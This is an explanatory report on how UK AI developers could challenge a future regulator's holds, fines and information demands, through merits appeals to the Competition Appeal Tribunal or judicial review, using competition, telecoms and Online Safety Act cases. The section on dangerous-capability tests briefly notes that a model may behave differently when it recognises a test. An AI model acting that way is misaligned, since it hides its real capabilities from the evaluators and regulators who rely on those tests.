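# Appeals and judicial review of UK enforcement decisions on frontier AI models

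## Which decisions about frontier AI could be challenged in the UK, and where?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon is a current example. As of December 2026, no UK public body has a general legal power to delay the release of such a model or to fine the company behind it. Ministers and Parliament, including its select committees, spent much of 2026 discussing whether to create such a power.

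Anyone who drafts an enforcement power over frontier AI must also decide how companies can challenge its use. In the UK, a business that receives an order or a fine from a public body can almost always challenge it before a judge. The statute that creates the power mostly determines which judge hears the case, how closely the judge examines the decision, and whether the company must comply in the meantime. Here, "the regulator" means the future body that would hold the power, and a "developer" is a company that trains a frontier model and decides when to release it.

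### What the law allows now

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023, is the closest thing the UK has to a frontier AI regulator. The government has no legal right of access to the most powerful models, so AISI tests them, some before release, by agreement with the companies. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement to Parliament on 12 October, the AI minister said that the government had spent the previous few weeks working with the AI companies and the US government to keep that access (Narayan, 2026).

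*Guardrails for growth*, published by the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November 2026, is the fullest parliamentary account of what the UK's framework lacks. The committee states that AISI is not a regulator. It considers that voluntary cooperation cannot guarantee that AISI sees a new model before release, that companies disclose incidents, or that anyone acts when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. It counts ten gaps in the framework, several of which bear directly on release decisions: no statutory power to get access to models, no requirement for safety evidence before release, no mandatory incident reporting, and no power to restrict or halt deployment (discussed under "Power to stop"). The committee wants legislation aimed at known risks and a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm. The report's summary contains no proposal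 about appeals, and none of the ten headings is about how a developer would contest an order to stop.

Developers currently have few decisions to challenge, because they can decline to act on AISI's findings. A court might hear a complaint that the institute had treated a company unfairly, for example by publishing a damaging test result without letting the company reply, but it would have no order to cancel or fine to reduce.

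Developers are still subject to existing law. The Information Commissioner can fine a company for misusing personal data, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can fine it for anti-competitive conduct, and Ofcom, the communications regulator, can fine services that breach the Online Safety Act, which covers some AI chatbots. In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) called this system of regulation patchy and confused, with many regulators responsible for some AI harms and no single body to co-ordinate them. There is already a route for challenging each regulator's decisions, and these routes are the obvious models for a frontier AI statute.

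### What Parliament is considering

The government's main measure so far is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the rules on how essential services such as energy, health and water protect their computer networks. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the bill brings data centres and managed IT providers under those rules and raises the fines. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that organisations would have to send a first notification within 24 hours of becoming aware of a qualifying incident, and a fuller report within 72 hours. The duty would extend to significant incidents that compromise a system's security but have not yet disrupted any service.

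Ministers have been adding to the Bill as it goes through Parliament. Woollacott (2026), in *UK gov floats new essential services measures in Cyber Security and Resilience*, reported that in August they suggested further measures for essential services, including a potential ban on buying from risky vendors. Such a ban would restrict who could buy a product. It would be considerably less restrictive than a hold, which is a binding order that forbids a developer to release or offer a model in the UK for a set time or until it meets a condition. Litigation over a ban could also be awkward, because the company that lost business might not be the one that received the order.

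AI itself came into the Bill in October. On the 12th, Narayan said in a statement that ministers were considering how the regime could deal better with AI cyber risks and loss of control, for example through the reporting of near misses. A week later the government tabled a clause. Accounts of it differ a good deal. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes a fairly modest purpose, to help the government learn how AI cyber security incidents happen and prevent repeats, with secondary legislation and a consultation to follow. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, a critical comment piece in UnHerd, says it would give very broad discretion to inspect AI companies, test their platforms and make them test their models, with sanctions for refusal. Smith argues that a developer anywhere in the world could fall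 under the Bill as a "critical supplier" if an energy company or a data centre used its model.

These accounts are compatible. Ministers can take a broad power for a narrow purpose, and the regulations that would define its reach have yet to appear. UK courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament, but they can quash regulations that go beyond what the Act permits, so a developer could challenge the regulations as well as any decision in its own case. Even on Smith's broad reading, inspection, testing and sanctions do not amount to a power to hold back a release.

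The Bill is not yet law. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and Business Quarter reports that the Lords will examine the Commons' amendments on 7 December. On 30 November the Prime Minister's Office said the government would pass the Bill and promised a further amendment committing ministers to review whether its rules should cover government services.

A general AI bill looks further off. On the same day, the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, appeared before the Liaison Committee, the group of select committee chairs that questions prime ministers, and proposed four principles for international agreement: humans keep control of AI at every level, developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents, independent experts can check how developers manage those risks, and AI serves as a force for good. Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee behind *Guardrails for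 growth*, asked the questions on AI and published the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). Burnham called the principles the start of a conversation and hopes to turn them into a "Manchester Compact" during the UK's G20 presidency in 2027. In the UK, he asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's expertise. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, Business Quarter's December report, adds that he indicated international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill.

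More than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham in September to back the MP Alex Sobel's proposed ban on superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government answered that a ban was not the right approach. Peers have also called for emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems, an "AI kill switch" (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*). Shutting down a model already in use would affect its customers as well as its developer, and some customers might also want to go to court.

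### Four kinds of decision

If Parliament created a regulator with real powers over frontier models, it would make at least four kinds of decision, and a developer would have different reasons for challenging each.

The regulator would first have to bring developers into the regime, either by naming a company or by ruling that a model crosses some threshold in the Act. Every later decision would depend on this step, and foreign companies could argue that they fall outside the regime. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that firms with headquarters in the United States and China develop most of the most advanced models, outside the UK's jurisdictional reach. Disputes over scope can take years. In 2022 the Information Commissioner fined Clearview AI, a US company that built a facial recognition database from photographs on the internet, about £7.5 million. The First-tier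 Tribunal overturned the fine in 2023 because, in its view, the company's activities fell outside UK data protection law. The Upper Tribunal reversed that ruling in 2025 and sent the case back. By then the dispute had lasted more than three years, most of them spent on whether the law applied.

The regulator would also demand information or access to the model. A developer might object that a demand is too broad, that it exposes trade secrets, or that handing over a model creates a security risk. Winning such a dispute is worth much less once the developer has complied, because the regulator has already seen the material. Developers may therefore be tempted to refuse first and argue later, so a dispute about data can become one about a fine for refusing.

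A hold is the most time-sensitive of these decisions, because the developer loses sales and perhaps its lead over competitors every week the order lasts. Wrongly lifting a hold could be worse, especially for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run and which the committee describes as difficult to control once released. The evidence will often be disputable too. Rough (2026), in *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing, points to continuing disagreement over what the risks from AI are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. Two competent people could disagree about whether the same test results justify stopping a release.

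A developer might challenge a hold, and a campaign group or a worried business might go to court because the regulator had refused to impose one. A developer can also choose not to release a model in the UK, in which case there is no public decision for anyone to challenge. Smith cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that 7% of models were released later in the UK than in the US or withheld from the UK; the figure for the EU was 11%.

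The last kind of decision is the penalty, a fine that the regulator imposes without a criminal trial. A penalty concerns what the developer has already done, so the facts are in principle available, and the regulator can repay the money if it later loses in court. A slow, thorough challenge does far less damage with a penalty than with a hold, although a very large fine can hurt a company long before the regulator repays it.

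### Judicial review and merits appeals

In a judicial review, a court checks whether a public body acted lawfully, fairly and rationally, not whether it made the best decision. The usual grounds come from a 1984 House of Lords case about trade unions at GCHQ, the government's signals intelligence agency. The first is illegality, for example if the regulator imposed a hold on a model that the Act does not cover. The second is procedural unfairness, such as relying on test results that the developer never had a chance to answer. The third, irrationality, is the hardest to show because the decision must fall outside the range of reasonable ones. A claimant has to apply promptly, normally within three months at most, and then needs permission from a judge, who refuses claims that are not arguable. If the claimant wins, the court usually quashes (cancels) the decision and remits it (sends it back)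 to the body that made it. That body may then make the same decision again, provided it does so properly.

In a merits appeal, the tribunal decides whether the decision was right and can replace it with its own. It can hear witnesses, examine the technical evidence and reach its own view of the facts. If a developer appealed against a 90-day hold, the tribunal might conclude that the tests justified only 30 days and order that instead. It could also halve a fine. The right to a merits appeal exists only where a statute grants it. Where a suitable appeal exists, the courts normally expect a company to use it and reject a claim for judicial review. Legislation would therefore usually determine which route a developer could take.

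Some statutes provide for an appeal but require the tribunal to decide it on judicial review principles. The Online Safety Act does this for Ofcom's main enforcement decisions, so a company's appeal against an Ofcom fine is much closer to judicial review than to a rehearing.

### The four venues

The Administrative Court, part of the High Court of England and Wales, hears judicial review claims against all kinds of public bodies. A developer would bring its challenge there if Parliament had provided no other route. Scotland and Northern Ireland have their own courts for judicial review.

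The Upper Tribunal has powers close to those of the High Court. Much of its work is hearing appeals on points of law from the tribunal below it. It also hears appeals against Ofcom's confirmation decisions. These are final findings that a service has breached the Online Safety Act, and they may require the service to take steps and pay a penalty.

The Competition Appeal Tribunal (CAT) is smaller and more specialised. It hears challenges to competition, merger, digital-markets and some telecoms decisions, usually before a panel of three that can include economists and other experts alongside a legally qualified chair. People who want a full merits appeal on a technical subject usually suggest the CAT, but it reviews some decisions, such as those on mergers, on judicial review principles instead.

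The First-tier Tribunal is the lower of the two main tribunals and hears many kinds of dispute between people and the state. One part of it hears appeals against the Information Commissioner's notices and fines. It also hears appeals against some decisions under the existing cyber security rules, on grounds set out in those rules. A developer designated as a critical supplier under the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill might well bring an appeal there.

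Each of the four kinds of decision already has a rough counterpart in UK law.

| Decision about a developer | Existing counterpart | Where the company goes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bringing it into the regime | A cyber security regulator designates an operator of an essential service | First-tier Tribunal |
| Demanding information or access | Ofcom demands information under the Online Safety Act | Administrative Court |
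| Imposing a hold | The CMA orders merging companies to keep their businesses separate while it investigates | Competition Appeal Tribunal |
| Imposing a penalty | Ofcom fines a service under the Online Safety Act | Upper Tribunal |

The venue depends much more on the statute than on the kind of decision. Appeals against Ofcom fines go to the Upper Tribunal, appeals against CMA fines for cartels go to the CAT, and appeals against data protection fines go to the First-tier Tribunal. Existing law does not settle where an AI developer would appeal a fine. Parliament could send appeals against holds to one tribunal and appeals against penalties to another, but two tribunals would then examine the same events.

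### An invented example

This example, including its dates and sums, is invented. A developer plans to release a new model in the UK on 1 March. The regulator brought the company into its regime the previous autumn, and in January it demanded the results of all the developer's safety tests. The developer handed over most of them. In February the regulator runs its own tests, finds the results worrying and imposes a 90-day hold from 1 March, which keeps the model off the UK market until the end of 29 May. The regulator later discovers that the developer withheld some of the data demanded in January and fines the company £200 million.

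The developer could contest any of the four decisions, but in late February it cares about the hold. Suppose the only route is judicial review, and the developer's best argument is that the regulator never showed it the February test results. If the developer wins, the court quashes the hold and sends the decision back to the regulator, which can then disclose the results, wait a week or two for a reply, and impose the hold again. In a merits appeal, the developer could argue that the tests were badly designed and the model is safe enough to release, and the tribunal would have to decide whether it agreed. If the developer could not see some of the test evidence for national security reasons, either case might need a closed material procedure, in which the court sees secret evidence that the challenger sees only in summary, if at all.

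Whichever route applies, the developer will want to release the model while the case goes on. It could ask for interim relief, a temporary order that suspends or preserves a decision until the challenge is decided. Alternatively, the statute might give an appeal suspensive effect, meaning that all or part of the decision does not bind while the appeal is pending. The developer could then launch on 1 March simply by lodging its appeal in time.

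## What happens in a full merits appeal to the Competition Appeal Tribunal?

The Competition Act 1998 gives companies a fuller appeal than most UK business regulation does. The Act bans anti-competitive agreements and the abuse of a dominant market position. The CMA itself investigates suspected breaches, decides whether they happened and sets the fine, which can reach 10% of turnover. In *Auden McKenzie (Pharma Division) Limited v Competition and Markets Authority*, a Court of Appeal judgment on drug prices, Zacaroli (2026) explained that the appeal has to be thorough because the CMA is not a court. A company's right to a fair hearing under Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights therefore depends on effective supervision by the CAT. An AI regulator that investigated developers and then fined them would raise the same concern.

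### Bringing the appeal

Section 46 of the Act lets a company appeal if the CMA has ruled on its conduct or an agreement it made. Section 47 extends the right to outsiders, such as a competitor or a customer, if the Competition Appeal Tribunal (CAT) considers they have a sufficient interest. The CAT's *About the Tribunal* lists the decisions they can contest, including findings on whether a company broke the law, fines and their amount, directions to stop the conduct, and urgent interim measures or refusals to order them. If an AI statute copied that list, a safety group with a sufficient interest could appeal against the regulator's refusal to impose an interim hold.

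Unlike a claimant in judicial review, an appellant does not need a judge's permission. It has two months to appeal from the day the CMA notifies it of the decision or publishes the decision, whichever is earlier, and the CAT extends that deadline only in exceptional circumstances. Two months is tight because the notice of appeal must identify each error of fact or law that the company alleges and any use of discretion it objects to. The company must also attach its witness statements and expert reports as far as practicable. The CAT can allow amendments later, but it may refuse to let the company add a new argument.

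In a 2024 case about the epilepsy drug phenytoin, the panel of three was High Court judge Marcus Smith, Eamonn Doran and economics professor Michael Waterson. The *Enterprise Act 2002, Schedule 4* (2002) requires the tribunal to give reasons for its decision and state whether it was unanimous or by a majority.

Both sides can bring evidence that the CMA did not have when it made its decision. Witnesses and experts give written statements, opposing barristers cross-examine them, and the panel also asks questions. The CAT sometimes hears rival experts together, so that each answers the same question in front of the other.

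The questions barristers put to witnesses can greatly affect the outcome of an appeal. In 2023 the CAT provisionally upheld a CMA finding that a supplier of hydrocortisone, a hormone replacement drug, had paid rivals to stay out of the market. In March 2024 it decided the finding could not stand, because it thought the CMA was alleging dishonesty and had not properly put the allegation to witnesses. The Court of Appeal restored the CMA's decision in *Allergan Plc and others v Competition and Markets Authority* (2024). According to Competition Intelligence (2024), a case-note blog, the court held that the CAT had misunderstood the CMA's case, which did not involve dishonesty, and should not have issued a provisional judgment and adjourned for a further hearing on fairness. The same dispute could easily arise in an AI case, because "the developer withheld test results" might describe anything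 from a filing mistake to a lie.

### Who has to prove what

The CMA has to prove the breach on the balance of probabilities, meaning that the breach is more likely than not. The company is presumed innocent and gets the benefit of any real doubt about whether the evidence meets that standard. The Court of Appeal called competition fines "quasi-criminal" in its phenytoin judgment, *Pfizer Incorporated & Anor v The Competition and Markets Authority* (Green, Snowden and Zacaroli, 2026). That label strengthens the company's right to know and answer the case against it, but the CMA does not have to meet the criminal standard, which would require it to make the tribunal sure.

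A company can still lose its appeal if it doesn't produce evidence to explain its conduct. In *Drug Rulings Clarify Pricing Test And Penalty Reviews*, Morrison, Carroll and Kloub (2026), competition lawyers at Wilson Sonsini, note that the companies in the hydrocortisone case accused the CAT of reversing the burden of proof. The Court of Appeal disagreed, because the CAT had only expected the companies to produce evidence to explain their prices, and the CMA still had to prove its case overall. A developer that blamed missing test logs on a software fault would likewise need a witness who could describe the fault.

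### What "on the merits" means

Schedule 8 requires the CAT to decide the appeal "on the merits by reference to the grounds of appeal". The tribunal therefore asks whether the decision was right, but only on the points the appellant has raised, and the rest of the decision stands. Green and colleagues repeated a formula from an earlier ruling, that the appeal takes the decision as its "starting, middle and end point". If the CAT finds an error, it must also decide whether the error affected the result.

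Much of the law on merits appeals comes from telecoms cases. Appeals against Ofcom's telecoms decisions used the same "on the merits" wording until 2017, when Parliament moved them to judicial review principles. Two 2008 rulings, both called T-Mobile v Ofcom, are the usual starting point.

In *T-Mobile (UK) Limited v Office of Communications* (2008), the Competition Appeal Tribunal (CAT) heard appeals against Ofcom's decisions in disputes between mobile companies and BT over termination rates, the charges for connecting a call to another company's network. A panel of three heard the appeals between 24 January and 5 February and gave judgment on 20 May. Mondaq's *CAT Provides Guidance On Ofcom's Dispute Resolution Powers* (2008) reports that the CAT overturned Ofcom's decisions and found several errors in its approach. But the CAT also accepted that a dispute might have no single right answer,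 and that it should be slow to overturn a decision reached by an appropriate method merely because another reasonable method would have suited the appellant better.

The other came from the Court of Appeal in December. Mobile companies wanted the CAT to hear their challenge to Ofcom's plans for auctioning radio spectrum. Tuckey, Jacob and Aldous (2008), in *T-Mobile (Uk) Ltd. and Another v Office of Communications*, held that the challenge belonged in judicial review, because a statutory tribunal should not interfere with regulations made under an Act. European law then required an appeal that took the merits duly into account, and the judges thought judicial review could do that. Jacob added that the law could not have been intended to make each country keep a second, fully equipped regulator just to hear appeals. The appeal body had to decide whether the regulator had got something material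 wrong, which is hard to do when the complaint is about a broad value judgement. By the same logic, if ministers defined "frontier model" in regulations, a developer might have to challenge the definition by judicial review even though it could appeal to the CAT against its own hold.

A later telecoms dispute is closer to the problem of AI risk. BT introduced new charges for connecting mobile calls to 08 numbers, and these rose with the price the mobile company charged its customers. Ofcom could not tell whether callers would gain or lose overall, and it disallowed the charges. The CAT overturned that decision, the Court of Appeal reinstated it in 2012, and in 2014 the Supreme Court agreed with the CAT. As the UKSC Blog's *Case Comment* explains, the regulator's decision bound the companies subject to an appeal on the merits, and the merits here depended on who should bear the uncertainty.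 The Supreme Court thought that Ofcom could not block charges merely because they might harm consumers, and that it needed a good reason to think they would. The ruling was on telecoms legislation, which favoured commercial freedom, but a regulator that held a model back because its tests could not rule out a danger would face much the same argument, unless its own Act required it to err on the side of caution.

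The CAT scrutinises fines more closely. Zacaroli endorsed the CAT's 2002 ruling in Napp that it has "full jurisdiction" to set the penalty itself, whatever method the authority used. Parliament has since required the CAT to have regard to the CMA's penalty guidance. In the hydrocortisone case, the CAT had asked whether the CMA's approach was defensible, concluded that it was, and dealt with long submissions in a few paragraphs. One appellant, Intas, had bought the business when prices were already falling and objected to a 400% increase in its fine for deterrence. The CAT never explained why it rejected this argument. The Court of Appeal sent the fines back and said that the CAT may adopt the CMA's reasoning but must first deal properly with any respectable argument against it.

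A company that loses in the CAT can appeal to the Court of Appeal. It can argue only points of law when challenging the finding that it broke the law, but the court can also reconsider the amount of the fine.

### The phenytoin case

Some patients depend on phenytoin to prevent seizures, and official guidance is to keep stable patients on the same maker's version. In September 2012 Pfizer sold the UK licences for its phenytoin capsules to a smaller company, Flynn Pharma, for £1. Flynn dropped the brand name, so the price controls for branded medicines no longer applied. Pfizer kept making the same capsules in the same factory. The price of the most popular pack rose from £2.21 to £59.53, and NHS spending on the capsules rose from £2.3 million in 2012 to £50 million in 2013.

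On 7 December 2016 the CMA found that both companies had abused dominant positions by charging unfair prices. It fined Pfizer £84.2 million and Flynn £5.2 million, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. By April 2017 the price of a pack had fallen from £54 to £9.14, but the dispute over the fines was still at an early stage.

In its first judgment, in June 2018, the CAT agreed that the companies were dominant but set aside the finding of abuse. The CMA had compared the prices with the cost of production plus a reasonable return, and the CAT thought it had paid too little attention to the price of phenytoin tablets and to the drug's value to patients. The CAT sent the case back for a fuller analysis without finding that the prices were fair. In March 2020 the Court of Appeal found that the CAT had made legal errors. According to the CMA, one error was requiring it to go beyond a cost-based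 calculation to show that the prices were excessive. But the court let the main result stand, because whether the CMA had examined the evidence properly was a question of fact for the CAT.

The CMA reopened the investigation in June 2020 and reached the same conclusion on 21 July 2022, this time with more than 300 paragraphs on tablets. Pfizer's new fine was lower than its first, at £63,300,000, and Flynn's was higher, at £6,704,422, according to the CMA. The Court of Appeal's judgment gives Pfizer's fine as £63,000,000. Both companies appealed again, and the hearing took place in November and December 2023, according to Pharmacy Business' *Pfizer and Flynn fined £69m for charging excessive prices for epilepsy drug*.

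On 20 November 2024 the CAT set the second decision aside as well. It accused the CMA of bias, of looking only for evidence of guilt, and of a series of legal errors. It then used its power under Schedule 8 to make the decision itself, though it could have sent the case back for a third attempt or ended it there. It still found that the companies had abused their positions, except in Pfizer's pricing of the 25mg capsules. It cut Pfizer's fine by 1%, to £62,370,000, and left Flynn's unchanged. As both sides could claim some sort of victory, the Competition Appeal Tribunal's *Reasoned Order (Costs)* (2025) left each to pay its own legal costs.

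The companies appealed against the remade decision, and the CMA appealed against the replacement of its original one. On 19 June 2026 the Court of Appeal set aside the CAT's entire judgment. It found that the CAT had misread the CMA's decision and blamed the CMA for mistakes it had not made. For instance, the CAT wrongly believed that the CMA treated any price above cost plus a reasonable return as automatically illegal. The CAT also gave tablet prices little weight, despite criticising the CMA for doing the same.

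The judges also held that the CAT had the power to remake the decision but had done so unfairly. Having found the CMA's work flawed throughout, it should have published that ruling first, told the parties what it proposed to do next and let them respond. Instead, it went straight on to make a new decision based on what the drug would be worth to an imaginary patient with a GP's knowledge and an above-average income, a test of value that the parties had no proper chance to address. The CAT might fairly have corrected the decision immediately if the error had been small and self-contained, such as an arithmetic mistake.

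The court asked for further submissions on whether to reinstate the 2022 decision and its fines. The fines were still unresolved when Morrison and colleagues wrote in late August.

### The invented fine and hold

Suppose Parliament had copied these rules into an AI statute and the developer in the invented example appealed against both its £200 million fine and its 90-day hold.

The fine is the easier case for the tribunal. The regulator would have to prove that its January demand covered the missing data and that the developer held the data and did not hand it over. If the AI statute followed the Competition Act, the regulator would also have to show that the breach was intentional or negligent. The panel would read internal emails, which can be very damaging. In the phenytoin case, a Pfizer employee had written years earlier that a similar plan "doesn't feel right". The panel would also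 hear from the staff who answered the demand, and perhaps from an engineer on where the company stored its test results.

The Tribunal would then consider the amount of the fine. A 10% cap would allow a fine of £200 million only if the developer's turnover was at least £2 billion. Under its guidance, the CMA starts from up to 30% of the company's sales in the affected market, then adjusts for how long the breach lasted, how serious it was and how large a fine is needed to deter the company. An unreleased model has no sales, so an AI regulator would need a different starting point. If its guidance did not set one, the developer would have a good argument that the £200 million figure had no basis.

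The appeal against the hold would be mostly about the February tests. The developer would attack their design and might also argue that the regulator tested the model without the safeguards customers would get. Both sides' experts would be cross-examined on all of this. The panel would then have the following choices under Schedule 8.

| Power | The £200 million fine | The 90-day hold |
| --- | --- | --- |
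| Confirm the decision | The developer pays in full | The hold runs to the end of 29 May |
| Set it aside | The developer pays nothing | The developer can release the model |
| Remit it | The regulator reconsiders the fine | The regulator reconsiders the hold |
| Vary the penalty | The tribunal sets its own figure, such as £80 million | Does not apply |
| Make any decision the regulator could have made | The tribunal finds a narrower breach and fines the developer for that | The tribunal orders 30 days instead of 90 |

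The last power covers only decisions the regulator could itself have made. If the Act let the regulator only hold a model or clear it, the CAT could not order a limited release to vetted customers, even if that seemed sensible. Since the phenytoin ruling, the CAT would also have to be careful about substituting its own reasons for the regulator's. If it rejected the February tests but thought the model dangerous on other grounds, it would need to warn both sides and hear them before imposing a new hold.

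The Competition Act's timetable is poorly suited to a hold. If the regulator notified the developer on 20 February, the two-month limit for appealing would expire on 20 April, more than halfway through the hold. The developer would no doubt file earlier, but would then have less time to prepare its expert evidence. Under the Act, an appeal automatically suspends a fine but leaves the rest of the decision in force unless the CAT orders otherwise.

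The regulator's burden of proof is also a difficulty, because a hold rests on a forecast, whereas a competition case is about what a company has already done, such as charging an unfair price. If the regulator had to show that the model would more likely than not cause serious harm, it could almost never hold back a model with, say, a 5% chance of helping someone to cause a disaster. The Act could instead allow a hold where there is a real risk of serious harm. The regulator would then have to prove on the balance of probabilities that the risk existed, which is a much more sensible thing to argue about.

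The forecast might also change during the appeal. If the developer added safeguards in March, the panel could consider whether a February hold was right on what the regulator knew then, or whether it is right now. For fines, the Napp ruling supports using the evidence available when the tribunal gives judgment. Applying that approach to holds would get safe models released sooner, but the CAT could end up deciding on release, with the developer bringing its latest fixes to the tribunal when the regulator ought to see them first.

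### Would the tribunal understand the tests?

Dangerous-capability tests are designed to assess whether a model could help someone do serious harm, for example by breaking into computer networks or designing a biological weapon. Experts disagree about what the results mean. A model may score low because it is safe, because the testers did not push it hard enough, or because it recognised the test and behaved differently. A high score in a laboratory may be weak evidence of what a criminal could do at home. Economists and accountants on the panel could follow the statistics and assess the developer's commercial losses, but they would depend on the witnesses to judge whether a model is dangerous.

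Courts often depend on expert witnesses, as when judges decide patent cases about genes and microchips after hearing experts on both sides. But this dependence weakens the argument for choosing the CAT. The Court of Appeal is reluctant to interfere with the CAT's findings because the CAT's panels combine legal, financial, business and economic experience that an appeal court lacks. On a biosecurity test, the CAT would have no such advantage over the Court of Appeal or the regulator. Expertise also doesn't guarantee a good result. The phenytoin case was about pricing, a subject the CAT specialises in, and the Court of Appeal found serious errors in both of the CAT's judgments.

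Parliament has already given the CAT work outside competition law. Under the Football Governance Act 2025, it hears merits appeals against six kinds of decision by the new football regulator, including decisions to revoke a club's licence or disqualify an owner. This is a precedent for widening the CAT's jurisdiction, but the football cases will mostly concern finances and character, so they will provide little evidence of its ability to judge an AI model.

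The obvious change would be to appoint members who understand machine learning, computer security and biological risk, but they could be hard to find. Many of the people who know most about these tests work for the developers, own shares in them or have worked for AISI. A developer would object to a panel member who had helped to design the test in dispute.

Telecoms law offers another method, under which the CAT must refer any price control question in an appeal to the CMA. The CMA normally has four months to answer, and the CAT must follow its answer unless it is flawed on judicial review grounds. An AI statute could set up a standing technical panel and require the CAT to refer disputed test results to it in the same way, leaving the CAT to deal with the law, fairness and the fine. AISI could not serve as that panel in a case where its own tests had led to the hold. The deadline would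 have to be much shorter, because a four-month reference would outlast a 90-day hold.

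## What does judicial review allow, and how has it worked for Ofcom's online safety decisions?

The Online Safety Act 2023 requires social media sites, search engines and similar services to protect users from illegal content, and children from harmful content. Ofcom enforces the Act, and its fines can be as large as the CMA's. But the appeal Parliament gave companies is much narrower than the one in the Competition Act, because the Upper Tribunal decides it on judicial review principles.

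### Which decisions go to the Upper Tribunal?

Sections 167 and 168 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* list the decisions a company can appeal to the Upper Tribunal. Section 167 covers Ofcom's register of services with extra duties. The strictest duties apply to Category 1, which includes Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and YouTube. A provider can appeal if Ofcom adds its service to the register or refuses to remove it, and it need not meet the extra duties while an appeal against being added is pending. Rivals and campaigners cannot appeal under this section.

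Section 168 covers appeals against enforcement decisions: confirmation decisions, penalty notices, and notices that require a service to deal with terrorism or child sexual abuse content. The recipient can appeal, and so can anyone else with a sufficient interest if the tribunal gives permission. A children's charity could therefore ask to challenge a fine it thought unlawfully low.

Under both sections, the tribunal must apply "the same principles" as the High Court in a judicial review. It can dismiss the appeal or quash the decision. If it quashes the decision, it must send the decision back to Ofcom, with directions if it sees fit. For example, if the tribunal thought a £50 million fine was twice what the breach deserved, it could not cut the fine to £25 million. It could quash the fine only if it found a legal flaw, and Ofcom would then set a new one.

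Neither list includes information notices, which are Ofcom's formal demands for data from a company. A company that objects to one must go to the Administrative Court, and so must a campaign group that wants to challenge Ofcom's refusal to act. But a company that ignores an information notice may later be able to appeal to the Upper Tribunal, because Ofcom can respond with a confirmation decision and a fine. In October 2025 Ofcom fined the US message board 4chan £20,000 for failing to answer its requests, and a fine of that kind can be appealed under section 168.

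Companies have a month to appeal against a categorisation decision, according to *Ofcom publishes Register of Categorised Services*, a guide by the law firm RPC. The tribunal's general rules also give a month to the recipient of a confirmation decision or a fine. Outsiders will have three months to apply for permission to appeal, according to the Tribunal Procedure Committee's *Reply to Consultation on possible amendments to the Tribunal Procedure (Upper Tribunal)* (2026), published in August. Ofcom had suggested one month, but the respondents, who included the Wikimedia Foundation and the trade body techUK, preferred three. One pointed out that civil society groups need time to study a decision, gather evidence and find the money. The committee made no special provision for complex cases because the tribunal can already extend time.

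| Ofcom's decision | Who can challenge it | Where | Time limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adding a service to the register, or refusing to remove it | The provider | Upper Tribunal | One month |
| Confirmation decision, fine, or notice about terrorism or abuse content | The recipient | Upper Tribunal | One month |
| Confirmation decision, fine, or notice about terrorism or abuse content | Others with a sufficient interest, with permission | Upper Tribunal | Three months to seek permission |
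| Information notice, or refusal to act | Anyone with a sufficient interest, with permission | Administrative Court | Promptly, and within three months at most |

The High Court and the Upper Tribunal apply the same principles, so the High Court's rulings on the Online Safety Act are a good guide to how the Tribunal should approach an appeal against a fine.

### Acting outside the power

A public body can do only what the law allows, and the court decides for itself what a statute means, so regulators get less leeway on this ground than on any question of judgement. Ofcom has lost a case on this ground. In 2015 it roughly tripled the annual fees that mobile companies paid for some of their radio spectrum, after the government directed that the fees should reflect full market value. The Court of Appeal quashed the fee regulations in 2017 because Ofcom had treated the direction as settling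 the matter and had not considered its other legal duties.

Meta, TikTok and X tried a similar argument against Ofcom's information notices. In February 2026 Ofcom sent each of them a notice asking for six kinds of information, including user numbers, content moderation data and the number of internal appeals by UK users against moderation decisions. The companies put forward five grounds between them in R (Meta Platforms) v Ofcom, which Administrative Court Blog's *Information notices under the Online Safety Act* (2026) describes in detail.

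Under a separate part of the Act, Ofcom can make companies publish transparency reports. These reports cover less than Ofcom's notices did, and Ofcom could not have required them until June 2026. The companies argued that Ofcom was using its general power to demand information to get round those limits. On 30 October Lord Justice Singh and Mrs Justice Collins Rice refused permission on this point because they considered it unarguable. They agreed that a public body must not use a general power to avoid the safeguards on a more specific one, but found that these powers had different purposes. Transparency reports are for publication, whereas Ofcom wanted this data for its own work and might not have been allowed to publish it.

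The principle the judges accepted could matter a good deal for frontier AI. For example, a statute might cap any hold at 90 days but also let the regulator forbid a release until the developer had answered its questions. If the regulator kept asking new questions after day 90, it would be using its information power to avoid the cap, and the developer would have a much better case than Meta did.

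Parliament's wording of the power could also affect how far a court looks into the facts. In a 2009 case about young asylum seekers whose ages Croydon council disputed, the Supreme Court held that courts must decide for themselves whether someone is a child, because that question has a right answer, but that the council should judge whether a child was "in need". If an AI statute applied to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, a court might well decide for itself whether a model had exceeded that amount. Whether a model poses a "serious risk" is more like whether a child is in need, so a court would be more likely to leave that judgment to the regulator. Parliament could remove most of the doubt by allowing a hold when the regulator reasonably believes that the risk is serious.

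### Meta's challenge to the size of fines

Meta's other case challenges the 2025 regulations in which Ofcom defined "qualifying worldwide revenue", according to *The UK's Online Safety Act heats up*, an overview by the law firm Linklaters. The maximum fine under the Act is £18 million or 10% of a company's qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Ofcom also charges companies fees, based on their revenue, to fund its online safety work.

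Meta wants both calculations to use UK revenue only. 5Rights, a children's rights group, puts Meta's global revenue last year at more than $200 billion, so a 10% cap could allow a fine of about $20 billion. Meta told the court that Ofcom had wrongly given itself the power to impose penalties of an "unprecedented" size, according to Law360's *Meta Challenges Ofcom's Worldwide Revenue Fine Formula*. Meta also objects to the way Ofcom calculates fines when several services with the same owner are jointly liable.

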